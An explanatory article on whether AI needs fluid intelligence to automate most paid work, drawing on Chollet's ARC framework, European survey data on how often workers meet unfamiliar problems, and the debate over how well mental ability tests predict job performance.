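# Whether transformative economic automation requires fluid intelligence

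## What fluid intelligence, crystallized skill and transformative automation mean

AI researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about what an AI system would need in order to do most of the work that people now do for pay. Some hold that broad trained skill is enough, because most jobs seldom involve a truly new problem. Others hold that the unfamiliar part of the work, even if small, would limit how far the economy can change. Two of the terms used in this dispute come from the psychology of intelligence. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve problems for which one has no learned method. *Crystallized skill* is the stock of knowledge and methods that a person has acquired through experience, or a model through training. *Transformative economic automation* means AI doing most economically valuable work, with a large and lasting effect on output or growth.

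### Two kinds of ability

The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in the 1940s that general intelligence consists of two abilities, and his student John Horn tested and extended the theory from the 1960s on. People use fluid intelligence to solve puzzles with abstract shapes, where they have no fact to recall and no rehearsed method to apply. They use crystallized intelligence when they draw on vocabulary, general knowledge and professional know-how. Average scores on the abstract puzzles fall from early adulthood, while vocabulary holds steady or grows for decades longer. An experienced tradesperson can outperform a quicker apprentice because she has seen the fault before. Psychologists later incorporated the theory into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) calls the dominant theory of human cognitive abilities.

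In people, high skill is good evidence of the ability to learn. Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have had a general ability to learn and could have learned much else. The same inference fails for machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge that went into building it carried over to anything beyond similar board games. A machine can be highly skilled with very little of the ability a human would need to acquire that skill, and the dispute about automation depends on this possibility.

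AI researchers have long disagreed about whether they were trying to build crystallized skill or fluid intelligence. Chollet contrasts two definitions of AI. In Marvin Minsky's, from 1968, machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. In the other, which goes back to John McCarthy, machines do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. An AI workforce could meet Minsky's definition without being able to do such unfamiliar tasks.

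### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Chollet wanted a definition of intelligence that skill alone could not satisfy. He defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for priors (the knowledge the system starts with), experience (the practice it gets) and generalization difficulty (how far the test departs from that practice). By this definition, if two systems have similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet claims only that researchers can use this definition, not that it is the one true definition.

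The allowances matter because a developer can make a system more skilled by giving it more data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Given unlimited examples of a video game, the table could play it well. But more examples would not improve its ability to generalize, which is set by the matching rule.

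Generalization difficulty comes close to what people in the automation debate mean by novelty, and Chollet gives it a formula. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces s, and H(s | t) the length of the shortest program that produces s with t already to hand. If S is the shortest solution that does well enough on the test, and T is the shortest solution that does best in training, then:

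generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

A value near 0 means that the training solution contains almost everything the test requires, and a value near 1 means that it contains almost nothing of use. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the logician Yuri Gurevich objects that the ratio depends on the choice of programming language. He shows that changing the language can add a constant to every program length, and adding a million to both parts of 1/100 gives a ratio of almost 1. In addition, no procedure can compute H, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. The formula makes the idea precise, but nobody can use it to calculate what percentage of a week's insurance claims was new. Estimating how novel real work is therefore requires rougher measures.

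Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to put the definition into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored input and output grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. In a made-up example, three input grids each contain several separate shapes, and each output grid keeps only the largest. The test grid contains new shapes, and the right answer again keeps only the largest. Solving the puzzle takes no language or schooling, only a sense of what counts as an object and of more and less. Chollet restricts the puzzles to concepts that, according to one theory in developmental psychology, people have innately: objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry.

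AI reasoning models have nearly saturated the first version of ARC, according to *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer. Harder versions have followed, but it is unclear how much a high score proves. *PotARCin* makes clear that the "skill" a solver acquires in ARC is the rule behind a single puzzle, whereas a new employee learns over months. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the risk that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a broader doubt when he asked Gurevich what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. For automation, this means that a system could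 score high on ARC and still fail on a strange insurance claim, or score low and still handle the ordinary ones.

### New to whom?

A problem is novel to the extent that it differs from what the solver has learned, so novelty depends on the solver. For example, an invoice problem may be familiar to a clerk who pays a company's invoices but novel to someone who has never done that work.

On Monday she opens a bill from a foreign supplier that falls under a cross-border tax rule she has never applied. Accountants elsewhere apply it daily and have written about it at length, so a language model has probably learned how to do so from its training text.

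An employee gets an invoice from a supplier. Her company has an informal arrangement to pay half immediately and the rest after the warehouse manager has checked the pallets. She has done this forty times, but nobody wrote the arrangement down, so it isn't in an AI model's training data.

A kind of tax that no country has levied before takes effect on Wednesday, and the first invoices under it arrive before any official guidance. Nobody has dealt with this problem before, including the clerk, and the model's training contained no examples of it.

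Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to a system from those that are new to its developer as well. If an engineer learns of the warehouse arrangement and writes it into the software, the system will process the invoice correctly, but the engineer will have done the adapting.

Arguments about automation can easily shift between these senses. Surveys of how often workers face unfamiliar problems measure what is new to the worker. How much of the work a given model can do depends on its *training coverage*, the share of problems in a line of work that resemble the model's training closely enough for the model to solve them. The *novel share* is the fraction of work outside that coverage. A job that feels full of surprises can still have a small novel share if other people have met the same surprises and left a record. Conversely, a task that an experienced worker does without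 thinking may fall outside training coverage because it is purely local, as with the half-paid invoice.

Test results are similarly ambiguous. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) observe in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that a system that fails a test may lack the capacity being tested or may never have met the material, and that the score cannot distinguish the two. A failure at work has the same two possible causes. More training data would fix missing material but might do little for a missing ability.

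### What would count as transformative

People use "transformative" in at least three ways. Some mean that AI can do most of the tasks that people now do for pay. Others mean that AI does most jobs from end to end, so employers no longer need people to do them. Still others mean that the economy grows many times faster than it does now. World output grows roughly 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over 23 years. At 30 percent a year, it would double in under three years.

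Well-known definitions of artificial general intelligence do not specify whether it must perform tasks or whole jobs. OpenAI's charter, which Subasioglu and Subasioglu quote, describes it as able to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which could mean either. They also mention a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that ties the term to profits above $100 billion, but profits do not directly measure how much human work AI has taken over.

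Whether transformative automation requires fluid intelligence can depend on how "transformative automation" is defined. Suppose that every job consists of twenty tasks, and that trained skill lets AI do nineteen of them. AI then does 95 percent of tasks but no whole job. Output might rise a great deal or only modestly, depending on how quickly people do the twentieth task and how much of the other work has to wait for it. On these assumptions, fluid intelligence would be unnecessary if the term means automating most tasks, but necessary if it means automating whole jobs. If it means faster economic growth, the answer would depend on how much output rises.

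### The two positions

In a long online exchange in 2026, two writers debated whether transformative automation requires fluid intelligence. One, the advocate of trained skill, claimed that almost nothing most people do requires it. On this view, most people spend most of their time on routine mental operations, and most of those who do reason from scratch at work would do as well or better by extrapolating from a huge memory of past cases, which an AI system can have but a person cannot. The advocate granted that current models have weak fluid intelligence but still thought near-complete automation was possible, with AI speeding up science while a few exceptional people supply the insights.

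The skeptic answered that people apply somewhat more general intelligence than the advocate supposes, that language models are somewhat less useful, and that the most important work would still be limited by human thought, because people freed from other jobs cannot simply be reassigned to whatever problem needs them. The skeptic was not very confident of any of this. The skeptic also had reservations about the terms "fluid" and "crystallized", which seemed to be only an approximate way of describing what matters, general intelligence. This is roughly the power to achieve results across many domains for a given amount of input.

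The advocate and the skeptic disagree less than they seem to. The skeptic accepts that people who have reached the frontier of their line of work, including a shop's floor manager, mostly apply skill they built up earlier. These people also apply some general intelligence, and the two writers disagree about how much that part matters. The advocate weights mental work by the time people spend on it, while the skeptic weights it by its importance. If a manager spends 39 hours of a 40-hour week on familiar business and one hour on an unprecedented decision that settles the year's profit, the novel share is 2.5 percent by time but could be most of the job by value.

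The advocate and the skeptic also disagree about what AI's success at programming shows. Both think AI systems have become very good at it without much fluid intelligence. The advocate infers that programming needed less fluid intelligence than people thought, and that the same is probably true of other work. The skeptic thinks the result may show only that tasks differ in how much general intelligence they need. If so, success at programming is a poor guide to the tasks that models still do badly.

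*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, an essay from the same year, takes a position between them. It treats the two kinds of intelligence as a continuum and argues that training large language models is better at building the crystallized kind. If so, AI would improve fastest in the fields for which companies collect or generate training data, and unevenly elsewhere. The essay gives only about a 20 percent chance that this seriously slows AI progress compared with fast forecasts.

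Chollet distinguishes automation from intelligence. A program that an engineer writes for a task encodes the result of the engineer's thinking, and he considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry a proof. He takes the same view of skill that comes from unlimited training data. This leaves a lot of room for automation. Performance on a task, he writes, is "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure of success" if the task as first specified is all that anyone wants from the system. That may be true for an employer who wants invoices paid. In Subasioglu and Subasioglu's terms, the employer needs human-level work and need not care whether human-like thinking produced it.

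But Chollet says skill at a specified task is not enough where a system must handle situations its creator did not plan for, or adapt to change without human help. His 2019 examples were fully self-driving cars, household robots and personal assistants, the last of which do office work. Under his distinction, the dispute therefore depends on how much paid work stays within what someone could specify or train for in advance, which is a factual question.

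That question breaks into several smaller ones. The first is how often workers meet problems that are new to them, and whether doing a job well depends on solving such problems. The second is how many of those problems would also be new to a broadly trained model, since an unfamiliar problem may be a fresh combination of familiar parts. If almost none would be new to the model, and systems can keep up as work changes or as opponents deliberately change it, then fluid intelligence matters little under any definition of "transformative" except perhaps the one based on growth. If a significant share would be new, the outcome depends on whether AI systems can recognize the cases they cannot handle and pass them to people, how much those cases hold back everything else, and whether much faster growth needs research that trained skill cannot do. The safety of an economy that runs on skilled but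 unadaptable systems depends on the same answers.

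## How often workers meet unfamiliar problems

Official surveys of working life do not measure how often people meet problems for which they have no learned method, but they do measure related things, such as whether a job is repetitive, whether it involves unforeseen problems and whether the worker learns new things. How common unfamiliar problems seem depends heavily on which of these measures is used. Nearly half of European workers describe their jobs as highly repetitive, yet about three quarters say they have opportunities to learn new things at work, so presumably many say both.

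All of these questions concern what is new to the worker, not what would be new to an AI model's training.

### What workers report

Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, has surveyed European workers since 1990. In 2015, roughly four in five EU workers said their job generally involved "solving unforeseen problems on your own". In rounds before 2024, interviewers also asked about complex tasks, monotonous tasks and learning new things. For the *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025), interviewers spoke face to face with 36,644 workers in 35 countries between February and November 2024.

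An unforeseen problem can still be a familiar one, however, such as a burst pipe for a plumber or a missing booking for a hotel receptionist. Many of the people who said yes probably had problems like these in mind, so the figure of four in five is a poor guide to how many workers meet problems they have no method for.

Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* reports that 76 percent of workers in the 2024 round had opportunities to learn new things, but only 44 percent said they had enough opportunities to use the skills and knowledge they already had. According to the overview report of Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 30 percent of EU workers are overskilled for their jobs, while 13 percent need more training to do their jobs well. These figures suggest that most people don't spend their days working at the edge of their abilities. They may still face hard problems occasionally,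 since someone who meets one baffling case every few months probably wouldn't say she needed more training.

Workers can also learn something new without solving a new problem. When a hospital ward buys a different infusion pump, for example, a nurse learns to use it from a manual or a colleague. In Eurofound's 2024 survey, 40 percent of workers thought technology had added tasks to their role. Most of those tasks were presumably new to the worker, but the seller of the technology had probably written instructions for many of them.

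The EU's Labour Force Survey, the official source of its employment statistics, measured routine in a much larger sample. In 2022 it included 11 one-off questions on job tasks, and 445,343 people took part. *Job tasks in the EU* (Sostero, 2025) analyzes the answers for Eurofound. When asked about the "repetitiveness of tasks", 47.7 percent of respondents called their work repetitive to a large or very large extent, 25.1 percent to some extent and 10.3 percent to little extent, while 7.5 percent said it was not repetitive at all. The rest gave no answer. When asked about "tasks precisely described by strict procedures", 37.1 percent said this fitted their work to a large or very large extent, and 32.2 percent said it did to little or no extent. The two sets of answers correlate only loosely, at 0.29, since a job can follow strict procedures and still vary from day to day.

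Sostero combines the two answers into an index of routine that runs from 0 to 1, with an EU average of 0.365. The occupations at the top, middle and bottom of the ranking include:

| Occupation | Routine index |
| --- | --- |
| Locomotive engine drivers and related workers | 0.565 |
| Ship and aircraft controllers and technicians | 0.545 |
| Nursing and midwifery professionals | 0.532 |
| Food processing and related trades workers | 0.531 |
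| Production managers in agriculture, forestry and fisheries (the median) | 0.377 |
| Mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians | 0.237 |
| Sales, marketing and development managers | 0.230 |
| Information technology services managers | 0.223 |

Nurses and midwives score the same on the index as food-processing workers, which suggests that the index is not the reverse of novelty. Nurses repeat the same rounds under strict protocols, but their patients also deteriorate in unexpected ways, which a question about repetition does not measure.

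Sostero was surprised by how little the broad occupation groups differ. He suggests that workers may judge repetitiveness subjectively, or that firms may organize the same job in different ways. Countries differ much more, with an index of 0.250 in Germany and 0.539 in Hungary. Among office clerks, 40 percent in Luxembourg report high control over the content of their tasks, compared with less than 4 percent in Greece. If these answers are accurate, how much a clerk has to work out for herself depends heavily on where she works, and a single novel share for all clerks makes little sense.

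The same survey has some indirect evidence on how much demanding thought people do at work. Only 9 percent of respondents do relatively complex calculations for half or more of their working time, and 51.2 percent never do them. A third never read manuals or technical documents for work. These figures are only weak evidence that most work is familiar, because someone with an unfamiliar problem may ask a colleague or experiment instead of reading or calculating.

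Other surveys ask more directly about problem solving. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covers people aged 16 to 65, asks how often workers face "more complex problems that take at least 30 minutes to find a good solution". The half hour covers only the time needed to think of the solution. Someone who meets such a problem every day therefore spends at least 6 percent of an eight-hour day on it, and someone who meets one a week spends at least 1.25 percent of a 40-hour week. However, the answers may include familiar problems, such as a kind of tax problem that an accountant has solved many times but still needs half an hour to work out.

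Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, has asked employees how often they respond to non-routine situations at work. In the UK's Skills and Employment Survey, workers rate how important it is in their job to analyze complex problems in depth. Someone who does this daily could rate it highly, but so could someone who does it twice a year when a great deal depends on it.

### Why "non-routine" does not mean "novel"

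Economists usually divide work into routine and non-routine tasks, a distinction that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced in 2003 to explain how computers had changed the demand for labor. In Sostero's summary, routine tasks follow explicit rules and are often repetitive, while non-routine tasks require problem-solving, creativity or dealing with people. Programmers at the time had to write out every step for a computer, so a task counted as routine if someone could state its rules.

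Truck driving was one of their examples of non-routine work. Nobody could write down complete rules for steering a truck through traffic, yet an experienced driver finds most of it familiar. A task can therefore be non-routine simply because the people who do it cannot explain how. This matters more for AI than it did for older software, because a language model learns from examples and may pick up a skill whose rules nobody has stated. Anyone who treats all non-routine work as novel will overestimate how much work a model's training does not cover.

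The same confusion can arise with highly skilled work. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of which job tasks involve doing things and which involve checking them, classes complex surgery as non-routine execution, even though the surgeon may have done the operation five hundred times.

Researchers often take their measures of non-routine work from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It describes jobs with 41 general work activities and nearly 20,000 specific task statements. O\*NET's administrators sample firms, then pick workers at random within them (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026, *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*). For each ability, skill and area of knowledge, O\*NET gives its importance to the occupation and the level of proficiency required. Neither number measures how often a worker has to work without a known method.

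A widely used index of "non-routine analytical" work also doesn't measure how often workers meet unfamiliar problems. According to *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, researchers calculate the index by adding up each occupation's scores for analyzing data, thinking creatively and interpreting information for others. An actuary who analyzes the same kind of data every month would score highly. Creative thinking has more to do with novelty, but a florist also thinks creatively when making her thousandth bouquet.

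Another weakness of O\*NET for this purpose is that its task statements cover what people in an occupation regularly do, such as applying fluoride to patients' teeth, but not a problem that came up once in one dental practice. Researchers who base their estimates on these statements will describe ordinary work well but may miss unusual problems entirely.

### What language models add

Several research teams have used language models to label job tasks. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) is the most detailed attempt, and examines how much of each occupation AI could do. The researchers had a model split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate each subtask's share of its task's time. Decision and judgment accounted for an estimated 6.1 percent of task time, compared with 24.6 percent for physical work, 20.1 percent for gathering information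 and 18.3 percent for processing it.

The 6.1 percent figure is not an upper limit on novel work. Its category includes approving a loan application, which a bank employee may do twenty times a day, and leaves out diagnosing a strange fault, which counts as processing information. The average also gives every task statement the same weight, regardless of how many people do the task. The model's instructions were to estimate times for a typical worker and to use the most common interpretation of any ambiguous task. These instructions are sensible for measuring exposure to AI, but they filter out unusual cases.

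Dominski and colleagues then had three models judge whether people keep an advantage over AI in each subtask. One reason the models could give was "reasoning under genuine novelty or ambiguity", which is close to what the automation dispute is about. But that category also covers tacit expertise. Its examples range from setting strategy during a crisis to a chef adjusting a recipe to the quality of the ingredients, which is a familiar problem for a chef. The study gives no separate figure for novelty. The instructions also told the models that AI agents cannot handle truly novel situations that require human judgment, so the models' answers partly reflect that instruction and are not independent evidence that AI fails at novel problems.

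The models that produced these labels ranked tasks similarly by exposure to AI, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between pairs of models. When Dominski and colleagues ran one model again on 1,000 tasks, its ratings of human advantage correlated with the first set at 0.89 to 0.96. The size of the scores varied much more. For AI agents, Claude's average exposure score was 47.1 out of 100, while a fourth model, DeepSeek, which the researchers left out of their final measure, gave 27.3. When Claude rated whole tasks instead of subtasks, its average fell to 32.6. Rankings are enough for comparing occupations, but estimating a novel share requires reliable amounts, and these scores moved by roughly 15 to 20 points when the researchers changed the model or the way of asking.

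Other labels measure neighboring qualities:

- **Unpredictability.** Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, had GPT-4o label 1,866 O\*NET tasks as predictable or unpredictable, and checked the labels with 24 people. They report high agreement but warn that both methods have known biases. An emergency doctor's evening is unpredictable, though she has treated most of what comes through the door.
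- **Complexity.** *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) counts a task as complex if it meets at least three of four criteria. One of them covers unclear goals and open-ended exploration, so a task can miss that criterion and still count as complex.
- **Originality.** *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which draws on 750 million Chinese job ads, scores tasks from 0 to 1. Creative originality averages 0.30, and routine codifiability, or how far the task could be reduced to rules, averages 0.54.

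The score of 0.30 is an average rating, not a share of time, so it does not mean that 30 percent of the work is original. Job ads also overrepresent high-skill occupations and overemphasize attractive qualities, as Sostero points out.

### Frequency and value

Even a perfect count of unfamiliar problems would leave out how much they are worth. Let *f* be the share of working hours that goes to novel problems, and *v* the value of an hour spent on them compared with an ordinary hour. Their share of the job's total value is then:

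fv / (fv + 1 − f)

If novel problems take 2 percent of work hours and an hour on them is worth the same as any other hour, they make up 2 percent of the value of all work. If an hour on them is worth ten ordinary hours, they make up about 17 percent, and if it is worth fifty, slightly more than half.

The value of *v* can also be below 1. If an office printer fails in a way nobody has ever seen, the solution may still be to buy another printer.

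Train drivers, pilots and nurses are among the occupations at the top of Sostero's routine ranking, but employers pay them partly for what they do in rare emergencies. Their few unusual hours may therefore matter far more than the many repetitive ones. However, a rare problem need not be novel. Pilots practice engine failures in a simulator so that they will have a method if a real engine fails. Fluid intelligence matters most in the even rarer emergencies that nobody has rehearsed.

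Surveys of workers are unlikely to reveal *v*. An Italian survey that copies O\*NET's questions asks separately how often workers do many tasks and how important those tasks are. Sostero found that the two sets of answers correlate at over 95 percent, and inferred that respondents do not really distinguish them. If he is right, a worker who rates the importance of solving complex problems is mostly reporting how often she does it. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* scores tasks for the consequences of errors, but each score applies to a whole type of task, so it cannot show that one insurance claim in a thousand carries most of the risk.

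### What range the data allow

The survey's yes-or-no answers don't measure how much time workers spend on unforeseen problems. Suppose that four in five workers meet such problems, as in 2015, and that each problem takes an hour. The problems would take up about 0.5 percent of all working hours if each of these workers met one a month, and 10 percent if each met one a day. Since many unforeseen problems are of a familiar kind, the share of hours spent on problems that are really new to the worker could be well below 0.5 percent.

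Workers therefore seem to spend between a small fraction of a percent and about a tenth of their working hours on problems that are new to them. This estimate is an average over very different jobs, and a research scientist might spend far more. It also depends mostly on the assumed frequency and length of the problems, so the true average could be higher than a tenth.

The novel share could be smaller than this if other people have already recorded solutions to most of the problems that surprise an individual worker. It could be larger if much ordinary work depends on purely local knowledge. For example, the clerk who follows an unwritten arrangement to pay half of an invoice immediately would not mention it in a survey about unforeseen problems. The survey data therefore do not rule out a novel share close to zero or well above a tenth.

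To narrow the range, researchers would have to study individual problems. They could contact workers at random moments or ask them to keep diaries. For each problem, they would record:

- how long it took to solve
- whether the worker had solved a similar one before
- whether a colleague had done so, or written instructions existed
- what a failure to solve it would have cost

Repair records and support tickets could supply some of the same information, and economists have already sorted customer-support conversations by how rare the problem was. The samples would have to be large, because rare problems may matter most. If an important kind of problem comes up once in 1,000 hours, a worker who keeps a diary for one 40-hour week has about a 4 percent chance of recording one. A thousand such diaries would yield around 40 cases.

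Researchers could then give the recorded problems to an AI model, first without and then with the firm's documents and past cases. If the model solved a problem only with this material, it had probably lacked local information that an employer could supply. If it failed both times, the problem might be novel or difficult for another reason, such as needing a long chain of steps.

Telling these apart requires a rating of unfamiliarity that is separate from difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the "atypicality" of test questions. "What is 2 + 2?" is at level 0, and higher levels are for tasks that a solver is less likely to have seen on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. Researchers could adapt the scale to problems from work diaries. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) instead defines novelty as the fraction of decisions in which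 an AI agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. By that definition, the half-paid invoice would be novel to the agent until someone told it about the arrangement.

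## What mental ability tests predict about job performance

If jobs often require people to solve problems they have no method for, people who are good at such problems should do noticeably better work. Many employers test applicants for a closely related ability, *general mental ability*, which is what different cognitive tests measure in common, so psychologists have about a century of evidence on how well it predicts job performance. People with higher scores tend to do better in almost every kind of job, but psychologists' estimates of the strength of this relationship differ by a factor of more than two.

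The tests measure a mixture of fluid and crystallized ability. Much of the evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service tested on workers in hundreds of occupations. Its general score combines results from tests of vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019, *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*). Vocabulary reflects crystallized ability, while picturing an unfamiliar shape from another side depends more on fluid ability. A link between these scores and job performance is therefore only indirect evidence about fluid intelligence.

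### How psychologists calculate validity

A test's *validity coefficient* is the correlation between workers' scores on the test and a measure of how well they do their jobs, usually a supervisor's rating. A coefficient of 0 means the test doesn't predict performance at all, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. If the coefficient is .30, workers who score one standard deviation above average on the test perform, on average, .30 of a standard deviation above average on the job.

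Psychologists usually correct this figure upwards for two reasons. The first is that two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, which lowers the observed coefficient. The correction divides that coefficient by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings. In the best-known set of studies, the observed coefficient was .28 and the psychologist John Hunter assumed a reliability of .60, so the corrected value was .28 / √.60, or .36.

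The second is *range restriction*. Suppose a company hires only the half of its applicants who score highest on a test. The people it hires will have similar scores, so the test will seem to explain little about which of them work well, even if it would have separated good from bad workers in the whole pool. Let *U* be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired, and *r* the coefficient after the first correction. The usual formula for workers hired on the test itself is:

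corrected validity = U*r* / √(1 + *r*²(U² − 1))

Hunter estimated U at about 1.5, which raises a coefficient of .36 to about .50, close to the .51 that he and Frank Schmidt later made famous. If U is 1.06, the coefficient rises only to .38. Most of the dispute over how well ability tests predict performance is about the size of U.

### Estimates from 1984 to the present

In 1984, John and Ronda Hunter combined 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, covering 38,620 people. They estimated its validity at .56 in high-complexity jobs, .50 in medium-complexity jobs and .39 in low-complexity jobs. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter reviewed 19 ways to choose employees and gave .51 as the figure for ability tests, which came from the medium-complexity jobs alone.

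Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, concluded that the true figure was much lower. They argued that Hunter's U is implausible for the studies he used, because test scores were not used to hire anyone in them. About 80 percent of the studies tested people who already had the job, and in the rest the employer never saw the scores. For these workers' scores to be as similar as Hunter supposed, their employers would have had to choose them by another method that correlated at .80 or more with the test. The highest correlation the researchers could find between ability tests and other hiring methods was about .50. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by a method with that correlation, the standard deviation of test scores falls only from 1 among applicants to .92 among those hired. In 264 later studies of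 the same test battery, U was 1.06.

Sackett and colleagues therefore left out the correction for range restriction. They combined the American studies with two European meta-analyses and arrived at .31.

Salgado and Moscoso had reached a higher figure two years earlier. They reexamined 467 of the original technical reports and found that supervisors agreed with one another more than Hunter had assumed, with a reliability of .70, and that the range of scores was somewhat less restricted. They estimated .50, .44 and .32 for jobs of high, medium and low complexity. But like Hunter, they used the spread of scores across the whole workforce in place of the spread among each job's applicants, so Sackett's objection applies to their figures too.

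More recent data give even lower values. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average observed correlation of .16, or an estimated .22 after corrections.

For each coefficient, the table also gives the chance that a worker in the top half on the test is in the top half for performance, assuming that test scores and performance both follow a bell curve. If the test did not predict performance at all, the chance would be 50 percent.

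| Estimate | Jobs and data | Validity | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunter and Hunter | High complexity | .56 | 69% |
| Hunter and Hunter | Medium complexity | .50 | 67% |
| Hunter and Hunter | Low complexity | .39 | 63% |
| Schmidt and Hunter | Medium complexity | .51 | 67% |
| Salgado and Moscoso | Medium complexity | .44 | 65% |
| Sackett and colleagues | All jobs, 20th century | .31 | 60% |
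| Sackett and colleagues | All jobs, 21st century | .22 | 57% |

Several psychologists have defended the higher figures. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the reasons for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected. A reply, *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cites an older finding that observed validities were almost the same in studies of applicants (.23) and of current employees (.21), which suggests that range restriction was similar in both. That is a fair point, but the restriction could have been slight in both. The same reply objects that supervisors' ratings may miss part of what makes a good worker. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* adds that employers have long considered ability one of the best predictors of performance, so many of the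 workers in these studies may already have passed a similar test. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023) recommends considering how much validity varies as well as its average. Sackett estimates that validity falls below .13 in about a tenth of settings and exceeds .49 in another tenth.

Sackett's case against Hunter's correction seems stronger, mainly because later studies of the same test battery found so little restriction. But the recent decline in the coefficients does not show that jobs now require less ability. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, analyzed 649 coefficients from four periods and found that the share of differences in performance that ability explained varied from 42.3 percent to 2.6 percent. They attribute the fall to education. Employers increasingly ask for degrees, so applicants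 for a given job resemble one another more than they used to. If a law firm interviews only law school graduates, a reasoning test will do little to help it choose among them, however much reasoning the work takes.

The difference between a correlation of .51 and one of .22 is large for hiring. It matters less for automation, because in both cases factors other than ability account for most of the differences in performance between workers. Ability accounts for about 26 percent of the variance at .51 and about 5 percent at .22.

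### Whether ability matters more in complex jobs

Mental ability tests predict performance better in more complex jobs, which is some of the best evidence for the skeptic's view that the most important work depends on general intelligence. Sackett and colleagues gave a single validity figure for all jobs, and *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* criticizes them for not accounting for complexity.

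The pattern holds without Hunter's correction, at least in his data. Hunter used the same U for all three levels of complexity, so the correction can be reversed. Reversing it lowers his estimates from .56, .50 and .39 to about .41, .36 and .27. Supervisors also agree less about workers in complex jobs, where the reliability of their ratings is .48, compared with .60 in simple jobs. Allowing for this would raise the estimate for complex jobs to about .46 and widen the differences. However, these numbers come from the older American studies, and the pattern may not hold in this century's jobs, where employers already filter applicants for complex work by education.

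Complex work, like non-routine work, isn't necessarily novel. The researchers classified jobs using a government dictionary of occupations, whose codes describe what workers do with data and things. Jobs at the top of the data scale involve synthesizing or coordinating information, and those at the bottom involve copying or comparing it. Ability could matter more in complex jobs because they contain more unfamiliar problems, or because they require people to learn and remember more.

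### Ability, knowledge and learning

Hunter used *path analysis* to study how ability improves performance. In this method, a researcher diagrams which variables might influence which others and uses their correlations to estimate the strength of each link. Hunter published one such analysis in 1983, and Schmidt, Hunter and Alice Outerbridge published another in 1986. In both, ability affected performance largely through job knowledge. More able workers had learned more about the job, and workers who knew more did it better.

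The revised coefficients allow a rough check. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of job knowledge tests at .40, higher than the .31 for ability tests, and cite a correlation of .48 between ability and job knowledge. If ability affects performance both directly and through knowledge, the strength of the direct link is:

(.31 − .48 × .40) / (1 − .48²) ≈ .15

The other .16 runs through knowledge, so each route accounts for about half of the total. The phrase "largely through job knowledge" suggests a larger share for knowledge, but the calculation is crude. The three coefficients come from different sets of studies with different corrections. Knowledge tests also miss much of what workers know, such as which customers pay late, and the calculation counts any effect of that missed knowledge as part of the direct link.

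Ability tests also predict success in training better than later performance on the job. In Salgado and Moscoso's data, the validity for training success was .62, .58 and .55 in jobs of high, medium and low complexity, compared with .50, .44 and .32 for job performance. The gap is widest in the simplest jobs, where ability seems to help people most while they are still learning. But part of the gap may arise because training grades are themselves largely test scores.

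Few studies separate fluid from crystallized ability, but one meta-analysis compared them using more than 400 studies from the past hundred years. Tests of crystallized ability predicted school and college grades, success in training and job performance better than tests of fluid ability did, including performance in jobs of medium complexity. If most jobs consisted mainly of problems without known methods, one would expect tests of fluid ability to predict job performance better.

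This comparison is weaker evidence for the advocate of trained skill than it may appear. According to Cattell's theory, people build crystallized ability by applying fluid ability to their experience over many years. A bookkeeper's large vocabulary and command of accounting rules partly reflect how quickly she learned when she was younger. Tests of crystallized ability may therefore predict performance well because they measure both what people know and how good they have been at learning. The comparison shows which test an employer should use, but it cannot show that fluid intelligence contributed little to acquiring the skill.

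### Age and experience

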